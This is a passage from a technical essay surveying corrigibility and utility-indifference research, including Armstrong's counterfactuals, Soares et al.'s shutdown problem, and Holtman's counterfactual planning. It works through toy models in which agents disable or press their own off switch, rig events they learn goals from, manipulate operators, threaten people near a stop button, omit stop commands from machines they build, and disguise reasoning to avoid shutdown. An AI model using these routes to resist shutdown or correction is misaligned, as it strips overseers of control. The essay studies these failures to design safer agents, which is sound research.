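R = I × R₁ + (1 − I) × R₀

where R₁ is the goal if the event happens, R₀ is the goal if it does not, and I is 1 or 0 accordingly. If even the complete record leaves it unclear whether the event happened, I is the probability that it did. A residual doubt therefore gives R₁ only a small share of the reward.

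For the harbour, R₁ could be good unloading and R₀ the safety of the goods, but the designer must choose how many units of one are worth a unit of the other. If he values the goods as the owner does, the machine has the owner's utilities and won't clear the quay. Valuing them at a two-hundredth of that sets w to 0.005 and gives the results in the third row of the table.

A second goal can do better if it covers different things. Suppose R₀ gives no value to goods that are on the quay in the evening and full value to whatever arrives later. Then the machine clears the quay in the evening, because the goods it destroys have no value under R₀, and protects the new goods in the morning unless δ is above 5/9. Armstrong's 2010 indifference method has much the same effect without a list of goods. It gives the machine a bonus that cancels the evening's losses and leaves the owner's preferences in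 force afterwards.

To write the list, the designer has to decide in advance which losses the machine may ignore. Suppose the quickest way to clear the quay also damages the paving, which will spoil goods worth 1 the next day if no ship comes. The designer didn't think to list this loss, so it counts in full. The machine compares 0.04 with 0.99 and doesn't clear the quay that way, so it no longer acts as if the ship were certain to come.

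Perhaps nobody knows how to write down the second goal for a more capable machine. *The president didn't die* considers an AI that behaves well if the US president dies on a certain 1 April, and asks how to make it behave equally well if he lives, without defining good behaviour. The post uses the president's death as its example because it is too public for a thermodynamic miracle to stand in for it.

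An agent that behaves well when the event happens won't necessarily behave well when it doesn't. Suppose the vice president would start a nuclear war if he took office, but is harmless otherwise. An AI might follow the rule "launch a coup if the vice president becomes president", which is safe whether the president lives or dies. If the president dies, that rule has the same effect as "launch a coup on 2 April", so good behaviour in that case doesn't show which rule the AI follows. If the president lives, an AI following the second rule would overthrow a government for no reason.

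The post then considers ways to hide the event from the AI. Forbidding the AI to base decisions on the president's death fails because it can use news reports of the death instead. Letting its decisions depend only on consequences, such as whether there is a war, fails because the AI could decide to build another AI that finds out whether the president died and acts accordingly. The AI's values can also make its decisions depend on the event again, through a contrived category such as "war if the president died, peace if he did not".

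One suggestion, from Daniel Dewey, has the harbour machine's fault on a larger scale. The AI keeps accurate models of the world, but just before each decision it changes one fact in them, so that the president is dead. If his death would have led to nuclear war, the AI acts as if an undamaged Paris were a crater. When it sees a barracks, it starts digging to find out what is left of the building. It uses accurate information about this world to pursue its aims in another one, much as the harbour machine uses the goods' real positions to clear them out of the way of a ship that isn't coming.

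### Tie-breakers, ceilings and caps

A more modest second goal would tell the machine to look after the goods only when all its options score equally on its main goal. At the harbour this instruction has no effect. Even with δ at one in a million, clearing still scores higher by 0.000004. The options tie only if δ is exactly 0, and a message that might be mistaken cannot reduce δ to 0.

Forcing the probability to 0 would cause another problem. In his 2010 report, Armstrong notes that if an AI works out beforehand that one outcome of the event is impossible, his method may have to average utility over an empty set of worlds, which means dividing 0 by 0. He recommends using a quantum measurement as the event partly because the AI cannot rule out either result in advance.

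The designer could instead treat very small differences as ties. With a threshold of 0.001, the machine clears the quay in the evening, when the difference is 0.04, and looks after the goods in the morning, when it is 0.000004. But the result depends on how the decision is divided up. Suppose the quay holds 100 crates and removing each one improves the unloading equally. Each crate makes a difference of 0.0004 in the evening, which is below the threshold, so a machine that decides crate by crate protects all of them. A machine that decides about the whole quay at once destroys them all.

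Another proposal is to cap utility, but a cap alone doesn't stop the harbour machine, whose utilities never go above 10, from clearing the quay. The proposal comes from a different problem, Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomically large reward and the agent hands over its money because even a minute chance of so much seems worth it. If no outcome can be worth more than some moderate amount, the promise isn't worth the money when its probability is small enough. A cap limits the possible gain in the unlikely branch, which helps only if the machine has something to lose in the likely one. With a weight of 0, even a one-in-a-million chance of docking could justify destroying goods of any value. With a weight of 0.005 and a cap that keeps any gain in the docking branch below 100, the same chance could never justify destroying goods worth more than 0.02.

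A ceiling on utility can even create the fault it is supposed to cure. Suppose the owner is so rich when no ship comes that his utility is just below the maximum, but it is far below the maximum if the ship docks, perhaps because the ship brings a large debt. Losing the goods when no ship comes then lowers his utility by almost nothing, so the machine again attends mainly to the branch where the ship docks. This fits a more general argument in Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. They call a theory timid if it permits an agent to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, as theories with bounded utility do. They argue that even timid theories tend to recommend some long-shot bets, and that such theories usually require an implausible degree of risk aversion.

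A cap on the value of goods the machine may destroy limits the damage directly without changing its goal. If the cap is 5, the owner knows the most he can lose, whatever the machine believes about the ship. None of the other remedies offers this without some knowledge of the machine's probabilities. However, a machine with a weight of 0 will destroy goods up to the cap if that helps the docking branch at all. A cap of 5 a night therefore allows losses of 1,825 over a year without a ship, while a total cap of 5 is used up on the first night and leaves nothing for the night when the ship does come. The cap also has to cover losses the machine causes by neglect, such as cargo ruined by rain while it polishes the crane all night.

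For some machines, the owner can avoid this problem. Armstrong suggests resetting an oracle once people have read its answer. The harbour machine could likewise start each day with a new goal. But a machine that has to keep working after the event was due needs a goal that suits what actually happened.

### What the unlikely branch looks like

All of this assumes that the unlikely branch is an ordinary one, in which a real ship needs a clear quay. That assumption becomes less safe as the branch becomes less likely. *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (Armstrong, 2015) gives a general recipe for such designs. The designer picks a random event that the AI cannot manipulate, such as a chaotic process or a recorded but unrevealed result. He then makes whatever he cares about depend on that event, and sets the odds so that the outcome he wants the AI to ignore is almost certain.

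The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs. An agent normally gives almost no weight to sceptical hypotheses, such as the idea that it lives in a simulation or that someone is feeding it false data. But one of these may be the best explanation of an event that should almost never happen.

Suppose the AI assigns a one-in-a-billion chance to being in a simulation whose operators overwrite the signal half the time. If ordinary noise overwrites the signal one time in a million, then once the signal has been overwritten, the chance that the AI is in the simulation is about 0.05%. If ordinary noise does so one time in a trillion, the chance is 99.8%, and the AI acts as if it lived in a simulation. Christiano concluded that there is a limit to how small the probability of the event can safely be.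 A designer could try to make the AI so confident in its picture of the world that it dismisses such hypotheses, but he expected that to go wrong quickly too.

For the AI on the wire, the danger is greatest after the ON code has arrived. It then acts on the chance that noise replaced the code with an identical one. If ε is one in a million, that chance is about 8 in 10³⁷. Even if the AI gives a probability of only one in 10²⁰ to someone having intercepted the signal and sent on a copy, this is about 10¹⁶ times as probable as the coincidence. If the definition of an overwriting covers such interference, the AI will behave like an agent whose enemies are tampering with its wires, rather than like one in the actual world. Armstrong had set the definition of a miracle aside as a practical matter, but it strongly affects how the AI behaves here.

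Christiano thought it a more serious problem that the AI's behaviour depends on what people would do when the event fails to happen. In Armstrong's original example, a button sets off the explosives almost every time, and the AI plans for the rare occasion when it fails. People who press a nearly infallible button and see nothing happen would probably panic and switch the machine off some other way. The AI would then plan for that panic, rather than carry on as the designers expect, as if the explosives did not exist. Armstrong similarly warns in his own proposal that designers must consider how humans would react to a real miracle, because the AI certainly will. At the harbour, an office that had ordered a ship away and then saw it dock might send inspectors, and the machine would spend the evening preparing for them.

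Christiano advised conditioning only on reasonably likely events, which he considered natural. The venue's one check in a hundred fits that advice. The wire could come closer to it with more noise and a shorter code. If noise overwrote one signal in a hundred and the code had ten digits, the AI would act beforehand as if it were 99.9% sure that the ON code would not arrive. Afterwards it would act on a chance of about one in 100,000, far above the one in 10²⁰ for an interceptor. But the makers would have to accept losing about one signal in a hundred.

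## When the agent can influence the event

The noise on Armstrong's wire suited his purpose because the AI couldn't influence it, but agents can influence many of the events that matter to designers. A machine may be able to block its own off switch, just as the harbour machine could use its radio to bring in the ship so that it could unload it.

### Riggable events

Armstrong and O'Rourke define such events in terms of histories. A history is the record of everything the agent has observed and done. For an event X, the indicator I_X gives each complete history a number between 0 and 1, the probability that X happened in that history. Write I_X^π(h) for the expected value of the indicator when the agent has reached history h and follows policy π from then on. X is unriggable if

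I_X^π(h) = I_X^π′(h)

for every history h and any two policies π and π′. Every other event is riggable. The docking is riggable once the machine has a radio.

Riggable events can make an agent give up reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In its example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal a parent recommends. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and as a doctor 1. The mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, so the child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask. Suppose that asking the mother also reduces the reward by 1, whatever the goal. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Yet judged by either goal alone, asking the father would have been better. The paper proves that, with a suitable relabelling of the rewards,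 any riggable way of learning a goal can lead to a guaranteed loss of this kind.

Unriggable events are not always safe either. The same paper describes a chess player whose side and goal depend on a coin toss. After heads it plays white and wants white to win, and after tails it plays black and wants black to win. Before the toss it can swap the two goals, but not the sides. Its chance of ending up wanting white to win is 1/2 whether it swaps or not, so the event is unriggable. It swaps anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, calling a goal uninfluenceable if it depends only on facts that the agent can discover but cannot change.

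### The wristband robot

The robot at the concert venue can also rig an event. It decides at the door who gets a wristband, and at the bar it gets a reward for serving people who have one. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, half the attendees are adults, each person has a two-thirds chance of appearing to be in their actual age group, and the human who deducts 1 for a mistake checks one person in a hundred.

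If the robot cared only about its work at the door, it would behave well. Giving a wristband to someone who looks adult leads to a deduction with probability 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300, and refusing that person leads to a deduction with probability 2/300. Asking for identification reduces the robot's reward by 1, which is far more than the expected loss from either choice. So the robot would give wristbands to people who look adult and refuse everyone else.

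The pay for serving drinks changes this. If the robot gives everyone a wristband, the human catches it with probability 1/2 × 1/100 = 1/200. In that case it loses 1 and cannot sell the person a drink. Otherwise it gains 1, so it expects

(1/200) × (−1) + (199/200) × 1 = 99/100

If it gives wristbands only to people who look adult, half the attendees end up with one, and it expects

−1/300 + 1/2 = 149/300

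The designer meant the robot at the bar to use the wristbands to identify adults, but the robot at the door has a strong incentive to make them meaningless. More checking would remove this incentive only if the humans checked more than three-quarters of the crowd. If they checked a fraction c of attendees, giving everyone a wristband would earn 1 − c and the honest policy would earn 1/2 − c/3, which is larger only when c is above 3/4.

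### Paying for a change of goal

The designer would like the robot to care about deductions while it works at the door and about drinks once it reaches the bar, without preparing for the bar in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this a seamless transition. Let R be the agent's goal up to time t and R′ its goal afterwards. Just after the change, the agent receives a compensation term, which they call a corrective reward:

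C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π_A, h)

Here h is the history at that moment. V*(R, h) is the most the agent could have expected to earn if the old goal had stayed in force. V(R′, π_A, h) is what the agent expects to earn under the new goal with its own policy, π_A. Adding the first term makes up for what the agent loses through the change, and subtracting the second takes away what it gains.

Before the change, the agent expects to earn V(R′) from the new goal, plus C. The two V(R′) terms cancel, leaving V*(R), so the agent acts as if its old goal would last. After the change, no action can alter C, so only R′ affects the agent's choices. By their Theorem 17, the agent's actions are optimal for R up to time t and for R′ after it.

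For the robot, R consists of the deductions at the door, and R′ consists of the pay at the bar. Giving everyone a wristband now scores −1/200, and giving wristbands only to people who look adult scores −1/300. The robot chooses the second policy, then serves anyone who turns up with a wristband.

One weakness is that the agent has no reason to protect the arrangement. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that it would expect to gain or lose nothing by deleting C. They suggest subtracting only a fraction 1 − ε of V(R′), so that the agent keeps a small interest in the new goal. That interest has to be very small, because with the robot's figures, an ε above 1/297 would make it hand out wristbands to everyone again.

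### The off switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask how to build a machine that accepts being switched off, which is an extreme change of goal. They call an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They assume that the makers have an ordinary utility function, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down safely. They want to combine these into one function that meets five requirements. The machine should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button. It should not prevent or cause a press. Any machines it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, the machine should pursue U_N.

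An obvious attempt is to score the machine by U_N if nobody presses the button and give it a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the machine's work is worth 10 units of utility, people will press the button half the time, and the machine can disable the button or press it itself at a loss of 1 unit.

| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it |
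|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 |

If the payoff is too low, the machine disables the button. If the payoff is too high, the machine presses the button or, if it can't reach it, might do something alarming so that people press it. The machine leaves the button alone only if the payoff is close to the value of carrying on, and that value changes as the machine works. If the work turned out to be worth 15, a payoff of 10 would no longer be enough.

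Soares and colleagues therefore adapt Armstrong's indifference method and let the payment depend on the machine's action a. After a press the machine receives U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E(U_N | no press; a) − E(U_S | press; a)

Both branches then have the same expected utility, so the whole action scores

E(U; a) = E(U_N | no press; a)

Until somebody presses the button, the machine behaves like one that pursues U_N and believes nobody will ever press it. After a press, f(a) is fixed, and the machine shuts down because only U_S still depends on what it does. The machine will not accept any loss in E(U_N | no press) to make a press more or less likely.

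### Managing the news

That seems to satisfy the requirements about preventing and causing a press, but the formula conditions on "no press", so it treats that as something the machine has learned. The machine can exploit this by controlling what "no press" would be evidence of.

Suppose it can choose a safe project worth 6 or a risky one that pays 10 or 0 with equal chance. The risky project scores 5 by itself, so the machine should choose the safe one. But it could also build a small arm that presses the button exactly when the risky project fails. Then nobody and nothing presses the button only if the project has succeeded, and the score becomes

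E(U_N | no press; risky project with arm) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The machine builds the arm. An intervention, which sets the button to "no press" from outside, would leave the project's chances as they were:

E(U_N | do(no press); risky project with arm) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Soares and colleagues use a coin instead of the project in their example. Heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0. An agent that watches the coin scores 5, and an agent that builds an arm to press the button after tails scores 10.

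The machine's indifference to the odds of a press doesn't prevent this. A press unrelated to the project would leave its score at 5. The score rises only because the press coincides with failure, so the formula averages only over successes. The odds of success hardly matter either. A project that succeeds once in a million attempts scores 10 with an arm, and the machine ranks it above a safe one worth 9. A machine that cannot reach the button could commit itself to doing damage whenever its luck is bad, so that people switch it off. If people tend to switch the machine off after what it regards as good news, it also has an incentive to change that tendency.

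Soares and colleagues compare this with evidential decision theory, which Lewis criticized for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". They suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem. The arm doesn't make the project succeed, just as avoiding a therapist doesn't cure anxiety.

But the machine isn't confused about anything. If shutting down is worth 0 in itself, f comes to 10, so the machine really does receive 10 after a failure. A causal decision theorist with the same utilities would build the arm too. Changing how the machine reasons about its own acts would therefore achieve nothing unless the designer also changed the payment, and he can do that in more than one way:

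| What the machine receives after a failure and a press | Amount | Score of the risky project with the arm |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the project, conditional on no press | 10 | 10 |
| Its value under do(no press), averaged over success and failure | 5 | 7.5 |
| What this failed project would have been worth without the press | 0 | 5 |

With the payment in the middle row, the risky project still beats the safe one, because the machine keeps the full 10 if the project succeeds and receives an average payment if it fails. The machine chooses correctly if it ranks its plans by the interventional expectation E(U_N | do(no press)), but not if the designer only inserts that expectation into the payment. To correct the payment, the designer needs the counterfactual in the last row, which takes account of what actually happened to the project.

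Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward belongs in that row if the history already shows the failure, because V*(R, h) starts from the actual history. It has a different fault, which is that the machine can still gain by avoiding shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers giving a machine the reward it would expect from the point at which it encounters the button. If that reward is 10, but the machine could get 10.1 by taking the button apart and using the pieces, it takes the button apart. The paper suggests giving the machine the reward it would have received by avoiding shutdown, here 10.1, so that avoiding shutdown brings no gain.

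*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) put the arm into a simulated car factory, where the agent could gamble its normal output of 10 cars. If it won, it made 20 cars. If it lost, it made none and the arm pressed the button, which would switch the agent off. An agent that was indifferent to the button took the gamble when its chance of winning was at least a half. The gamble breaks even at that point, since 0.5 × 20 = 10, so the agent valued the gamble correctly and gave no weight to the risk of being switched off.

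Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether we keep the rule against causing a press. Thorstad drops the rule from his statement of the problem, because an agent might do well to encourage its own shutdown if continuing would lead to catastrophe. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps it. Dropping the rule would excuse the car factory's agent, but the machine with the risky project would still fail Thorstad's requirement that an agent pursue its goals competently, because it chooses an average of 5 over a certain 6.

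### Scoring the machine as if it had refused

A more recent design avoids conditioning on the button altogether. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives the machine the power to refuse a shutdown request at no cost, then rewards it as if it had refused, whether or not it did. In his notation, Q(s, a, refuse) is the value that the original goal assigns to taking action a in situation s while refusing any request. The new reward is

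R_C = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the machine accepts requests, and Q(s, a, refuse) if it doesn't

where δ is a small bonus. The machine considers only its immediate reward, which it receives as soon as it chooses, so it has no future reward to protect by staying in operation.

Such a machine gains nothing from using the arm. If the project fails and the button is pressed, its score depends on what it would have had if it had refused to shut down, which is 0 because the project failed. The risky project therefore scores 5 and the safe one 6.

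Hudson gives the example of a machine crossing a grid to reach a target. One square on the direct path may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. With its original goal, the machine goes straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designer forbids refusal, it detours to the button. If the designer rewards acceptance instead, it goes back to trigger more requests. With the transformed goal, it goes straight to the target and accepts a request if one comes. Hudson reports that the transformed goal worked in grid experiments, and that putting the idea into a language model's instructions greatly reduced how often the model disguised its reasoning to avoid shutdown.

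The design relies on the machine losing some utility if it prevents a request in any other way. If it can break the button without losing utility, it has no reason not to, so Hudson advises ensuring that disrupting the channel reduces the machine's utility at least slightly.

### What compensation leaves out

A compensated machine also has no incentive to make the things it builds obey the button. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery, and including a stop command lowers the value of its work from 10 to 9.99. If the machinery carries on after a press, U_S is −1,000. The compensation f is then 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, so the machine ends up with 10 whether or not there is a press. With the stop command it would end up with 9.99, so it leaves the command out. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however little the machine gains by omitting the command and however terrible the result.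 They trace it to a conflict between their own requirements, since a machine that acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser until a press will not give up any utility to prepare for one.

Indifference to a button press also does not make the machine honest with the people who might press the button. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that compensation makes a machine obey shutdown requests under several assumptions, one of which is that the machine's behaviour leaves people able to recognise when they need to make a request. They also give an example in which this assumption fails. An operator prefers shutdown half the time and requests it whenever he prefers it, unless the machine has manipulated him. Manipulation raises the machine's own reward, so it manipulates him and then obeys whatever he asks. His expected utility is −1/4, whereas it would be 0 if the machine simply shut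 down. Causal indifference, a related method that intervenes on the request instead of conditioning on it, leads to the same behaviour here.

### What would have happened under a default policy

Compensation accepts that the agent can influence the event and tries to take the profit out of it. Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose replacing the event with one that the agent cannot influence. Their policy counterfactual makes the reward depend on whether X would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed default policy, π₀. Call this new event Y. Its probability, given a history h, is

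I_Y(h) = Σ P(s | h) × P(X | s, π₀)

where s runs over the situations in which the agent might have started. The last factor concerns only the default policy, so nothing the agent does can change it. The agent's actions do affect what it learns about its starting situation, but it cannot expect in advance to learn something that points in a particular direction. Y is therefore unriggable.

The default policy for the robot is to ask everyone for identification. Under that policy every adult would have a wristband and no minor would, so Y is the event that the person is an adult. The robot gains 1 for serving someone who would have had a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone who wouldn't. Handing out extra wristbands no longer earns it anything at the bar, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults. The default would be a terrible policy to follow, with an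 average score of −1 per attendee, but the robot only has to predict what would have happened under it.

Armstrong and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on a small grid with a mother, a father, a pile of money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents would have recommended medicine. An ordinary agent learned to avoid both parents and take the money. Without asking, it gave each goal a probability of one half, so it calculated its reward as 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor's goal, which it had avoided learning, its reward was −0.1. An agent whose goal was whatever the mother would have said under the default policy went straight to the stethoscope and received 0.9.

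The method needs a sensible default policy and an agent that can predict that policy's consequences. It also means that people lose the control they had through the actual event. The robot's reward at the bar now depends on how old a customer is, and the wristband matters only as evidence of age. This loss of control is more serious with an off switch. Suppose the default is that the machine stands still, and its goal changes if people would have pressed the button in that case. Using the arm gains it nothing, so it chooses the safe project. But nobody would switch off a machine for standing still. If it starts to wreck the quay and the owner presses the button, its goal doesn't change, because he wouldn't have pressed the button under the default. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge more generally that if people can modify what an agent is learning while it runs, the process is almost certainly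 riggable.

### Rewards that count only after an independent check

Armstrong and O'Rourke's causal counterfactual is meant to give people back control of the actual event. It uses two unriggable events, Y₁ and Y₀. Y₁ must guarantee X whatever the agent does, and Y₀ must guarantee that X doesn't happen. The reward is

R = I_Y₁ × R₁ + I_Y₀ × R₀

where R₁ is the goal the agent should have if X happens and R₀ is its goal otherwise. Each of the two events must be independent of the goal attached to it, and the agent must never be able to rule out both.

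Let the two events be Y₁, that a human at the venue checked this person and found an adult, and Y₀, that a human checked them and found a minor. A checked adult always leaves the door with a wristband and a checked minor never does, whatever the robot decided. Each event has a probability of 1/200 before the robot sees the person. The robot cannot change these probabilities, so it gains nothing by giving out extra wristbands, and its decision at the door depends only on the deductions.

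At the bar, a wristband rules out Y₀. The only remaining case that matters to the robot is one in which a human found an adult, so it serves the customer. A bare wrist rules out Y₁, so the robot refuses. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove more generally that the agent pursues R₁ once X is certain and R₀ once X is certain not to happen. As before, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes to be adults, but now it relies on the wristband itself.

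The drawback is that unchecked cases, which are nearly all of them, don't count. The robot's only reason to serve a customer who looked adult at the door is the 2/299 chance that a human checked and found an adult. If pouring a drink carried a penalty of 0.01, the robot would refuse such customers unless the designer scaled up the rewards. The designer also needs a check that really is independent.

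Armstrong had already suggested this for an off switch in his 2015 recipe. The button would change the machine's goal only if somebody pressed it and the recipe's random event also occurred. The designer would compute the compensation from the rare cases in which the random event didn't occur. That event is independent of how a project turns out, so conditioning on those cases gives the risky project a score of 5, with or without an arm. Nate Soares objected in the comments that this amounts to causal decision theory. Armstrong replied that he meant the method for supposing that outside events had gone differently, not for the agent's own decisions.

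The full method could use a hidden lottery at the harbour. On one night in a hundred the lottery presses the machine's button, on another it disconnects the button, and on the other ninety-eight the owner decides. The machine's utility is U_S on nights when the lottery presses the button, U_N on nights when the lottery disconnects it, and 0 otherwise. If the machine receives a shutdown signal, it knows that the button is connected, so only U_S can matter and it shuts down, even though the signal almost certainly came from the owner. If no signal comes, it works. The risky project scores 5 and the safe one 6, because the arm does nothing on a night when the button is disconnected. The machine also has a reason to build equipment that obeys the button, since U_S counts on some nights.

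The owner keeps real control on most nights but has no off switch on three or four nights a year. The machine gains from working only on those nights, so it has a strong incentive to find out when they are.

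## Planning in a world model that is wrong on purpose

The hidden lottery at the harbour left the owner without a working button on a few nights a year. He could instead keep the button connected every night and include the lottery only in the model the machine uses for planning. The machine would still learn accurate facts about the harbour, but it would choose its actions by planning in a planning world, a model that its designer has deliberately made false in some respect.

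Holtman (2021) developed this into a general method in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to hypothetical machines that can solve every kind of problem at least as well as people.

### Two worlds and one action

Holtman describes each machine with two diagrams of nodes, with arrows from causes to effects. The first diagram shows the learning world, which is normally the real one. In it, the machine acts, its surroundings change, and the machine records what it observes. A learning system turns these records into a prediction function, which estimates what will follow from any action in any situation.

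The second diagram shows the planning world. It starts from the present state of the surroundings, uses the prediction function to project the results of each course of action, and adds nodes for rewards. The machine finds the policy with the highest expected reward in this planning world and takes that policy's first action in the real world. It then observes the result and builds a new planning world from the new state.

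If the designer changes nothing, the planning world is the machine's best forecast. To get a counterfactual planner, he alters the second diagram and leaves the first alone. For example, he can end the planning world after a fixed number of steps. The machine will still run for as long as he likes, but it will never start a project whose benefits would come only after the cutoff.

To model a stop button, Holtman gives the learning world an extra node set to "go" or "stop". Pressing the button switches the node to "stop" permanently, and a fixed rule then makes the machine do nothing. The planning world has no such node. People can still press the button there, but the machine keeps acting, so it gains nothing directly by preventing a press.

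Holtman distinguishes two agents to answer the objection that a clever enough machine would notice that the real button reduces its reward, and remove it. The reward function belongs to the agent in the planning world, where the button has no effect. The machine in the real world performs that agent's actions and has no reward of its own for the button to reduce. One could still call the machine a maximiser by awarding it a point whenever it does what its program prescribes, but any behaviour would be rational by that standard. Holtman's reply is correct for a machine built to the specification, but it doesn't show that a machine trained to behave this way would work the same way internally.

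### The input terminal

People rarely specify a goal correctly on the first try, so Holtman also designed a terminal through which they can send the machine a better reward function while it runs. In his example, owners who want to increase human happiness start by having the machine count smiling people. Once it finds that it can raise the count with drugs that make people smile, they tell it to ignore people on those drugs.

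A terminal is dangerous if the planning world is accurate. Suppose the function shown on the terminal at each step determines the machine's reward for that step, and the present function counts new paperclips. The machine can make 10 paperclips, or it can type in a function that always returns 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Typing gives no reward now but 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at the next step, so the machine types. It would fight people for control of the terminal even if it had only a 1% chance of winning.

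Holtman redraws the arrows so that every future reward in the planning world comes from the function that the terminal shows now. New functions can still appear on the terminal, but no reward depends on them. If the machine typed now, it would make 10 fewer paperclips and gain nothing later, so it makes the paperclips.

He uses the same diagrams to define indifference. Take a planning world p and a node X in it. Make a copy, q, in which X ignores its usual causes and takes its value from some distribution D instead. The agent is indifferent to X if

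U_p = U_q for every D

where U is the expected utility of the best policy in each world. With the accurate planning world, putting the huge function on tomorrow's terminal raises U enormously, so the agent is not indifferent. With the altered one, U stays the same whatever D puts there. A designer can often see this from the diagram without calculating anything, because an agent is indifferent to any node it can affect if no chain of arrows runs from its decisions through that node to a reward. Deleting all the rewards would make the agent indifferent to everything, but it would also make it useless.

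Holtman notes that this machine behaves exactly like one he built earlier with a compensation term. The diagrams have the advantage of showing why it behaves this way.

### Several days of contradiction

Suppose the terminal at the harbour tells the machine which cargo to handle. Stacking any cargo by hand is worth 3 a day. The machine can instead build special equipment for one kind of cargo, which takes two days and makes the third day worth 12. It plans three days ahead every morning, but the owner changes the cargo every night.

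| Day | Cargo on the terminal | Assumption in the planning world | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timber | Timber from now on | Starts a timber ramp |
| 2 | Grain | Grain from now on | Leaves the ramp and starts a grain chute |
| 3 | Wool | Wool from now on | Leaves the chute and starts a wool hoist |

Every morning the machine compares a reward of 12 for building with a reward of 9 for stacking, so it builds. After three days it has earned nothing, while stacking would have earned 9. Its record shows that the owner changes the cargo every night, and its learning system may predict the next change almost perfectly. But the prediction doesn't affect the plan, because no reward in the planning world depends on it.

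A machine that believed the terminal had jammed on "timber" would have to explain how "grain" came to appear there, as the Kennedy agent had to explain the films. The counterfactual planner has nothing to explain, because its planning world is false only about the future, and each morning the machine replaces that world with a new one built from the latest facts. It therefore stops working for timber as soon as the owner switches to grain, whereas the harbour agent with the conditional goal kept clearing the quay for a ship that had gone home. However, the planner never learns to prepare for the next switch.

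How much the machine loses depends on how often the owner uses the terminal. If he changes the cargo once a month, it loses at most two days of building, worth 6, each time. An accurate planner could avoid that loss by stacking when it expected a change, but it would also have a reason to lock the owner out of the terminal room.

### What the planning world still contains

Although the machine is indifferent to the terminal's signal, Holtman points out that a paperclip maker might still melt the terminal down for metal or take its parts. He proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping scrap and spare parts closer by.

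The planning world also contains models of people. In Holtman's earlier simulations, these modelled people physically attacked the machine because their terminal didn't work. The real people have a working terminal and so don't have this reason to attack, but the machine chooses its real actions based on what it expects to happen in the planning world.

A machine with the stop button may consider threatening to kill people unless they help it make paperclips. The people in its model believe that the button works, so the threat will frighten them more if the machine blocks their way to the button first. This gives the machine a reason to control the button, even though pressing it would not stop the machine in the planning world. The plan fails if people can always reach the button in time. Holtman also adds two automatic stops, one after a set time and one when the expected utility of the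 machine's best plan passes a limit. A threat with very high expected utility might exceed the limit and stop the machine before it took the first step, but a threat with lower expected utility could stay below it.

A designer could also give the people in the planning world powerful weapons, which would make the machine less willing to start a fight. Holtman warns that this might make the machine with the terminal more dangerous, because the people in its planning world are the ones who attack. For that machine, it is easier to remove from the planning world weapons that people really have, so that the machine doesn't anticipate them. Holtman suggests thinking of an emergency stop button on the terminal as one of these invisible weapons.

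None of this makes the machine put stop buttons on other machines it builds, and it is unlikely to do so because they don't help it earn reward in the planning world. The limit on expected utility applies to the combined power of all the machines, but if they exceed it only after the second machine has started, the first stops and the second keeps running. Holtman calls the general problem unsolved.

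### Planning for both instructions

A machine that plans both for being told to stop and for being told to carry on has a reason to build machines that can be stopped. Taylor (2016) describes such a machine in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, using an invisible three-sided die that works like the harbour lottery. The die blocks the button with a tiny probability ε, presses the button with the same probability, and otherwise does nothing. Taylor gives weight q to the case in which the die blocks the button and the ordinary task counts, and 1 − q to the case in which it presses the button and shutting down counts.

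Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in either case that matters, so the machine has no reason to do it. The die imitates an intervention. A designer can leave out the die and write the intervention straight into the machine's score:

q × E(U_N | do(no press)) + (1 − q) × E(U_S | do(press))

As before, U_N is the utility for the ordinary task and U_S is the utility for shutting down. The real button now works every night. Taylor expects the machine to gather resources and put off important decisions until it sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then to pursue whichever goal applies.

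Carey and Everitt call this method causal indifference. They write H for the human's instruction, which is 1 to carry on and 0 to shut down. The machine makes one decision before the instruction and another after it, and it plans as if the first decision had no effect on H. In their version, the two terms have equal weight, and U_S is a large penalty for failing to shut down.

The older indifference method, called utility indifference, allows for only one instruction before the button is pressed, which is to carry on. In the example of the machine that wrote software for heavy machinery, if the designer fixes the instruction at "carry on", the machine scores 10 without a stop command and 9.99 with one, so it leaves the command out. If he instead adds the scores for carrying on and shutting down, leaving the command out scores 10 − 1,000 = −990 and including it scores 9.99. The machine then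 includes the command as long as shutting down gets more than about one part in 100,000 of the total weight, however unlikely a real press is.

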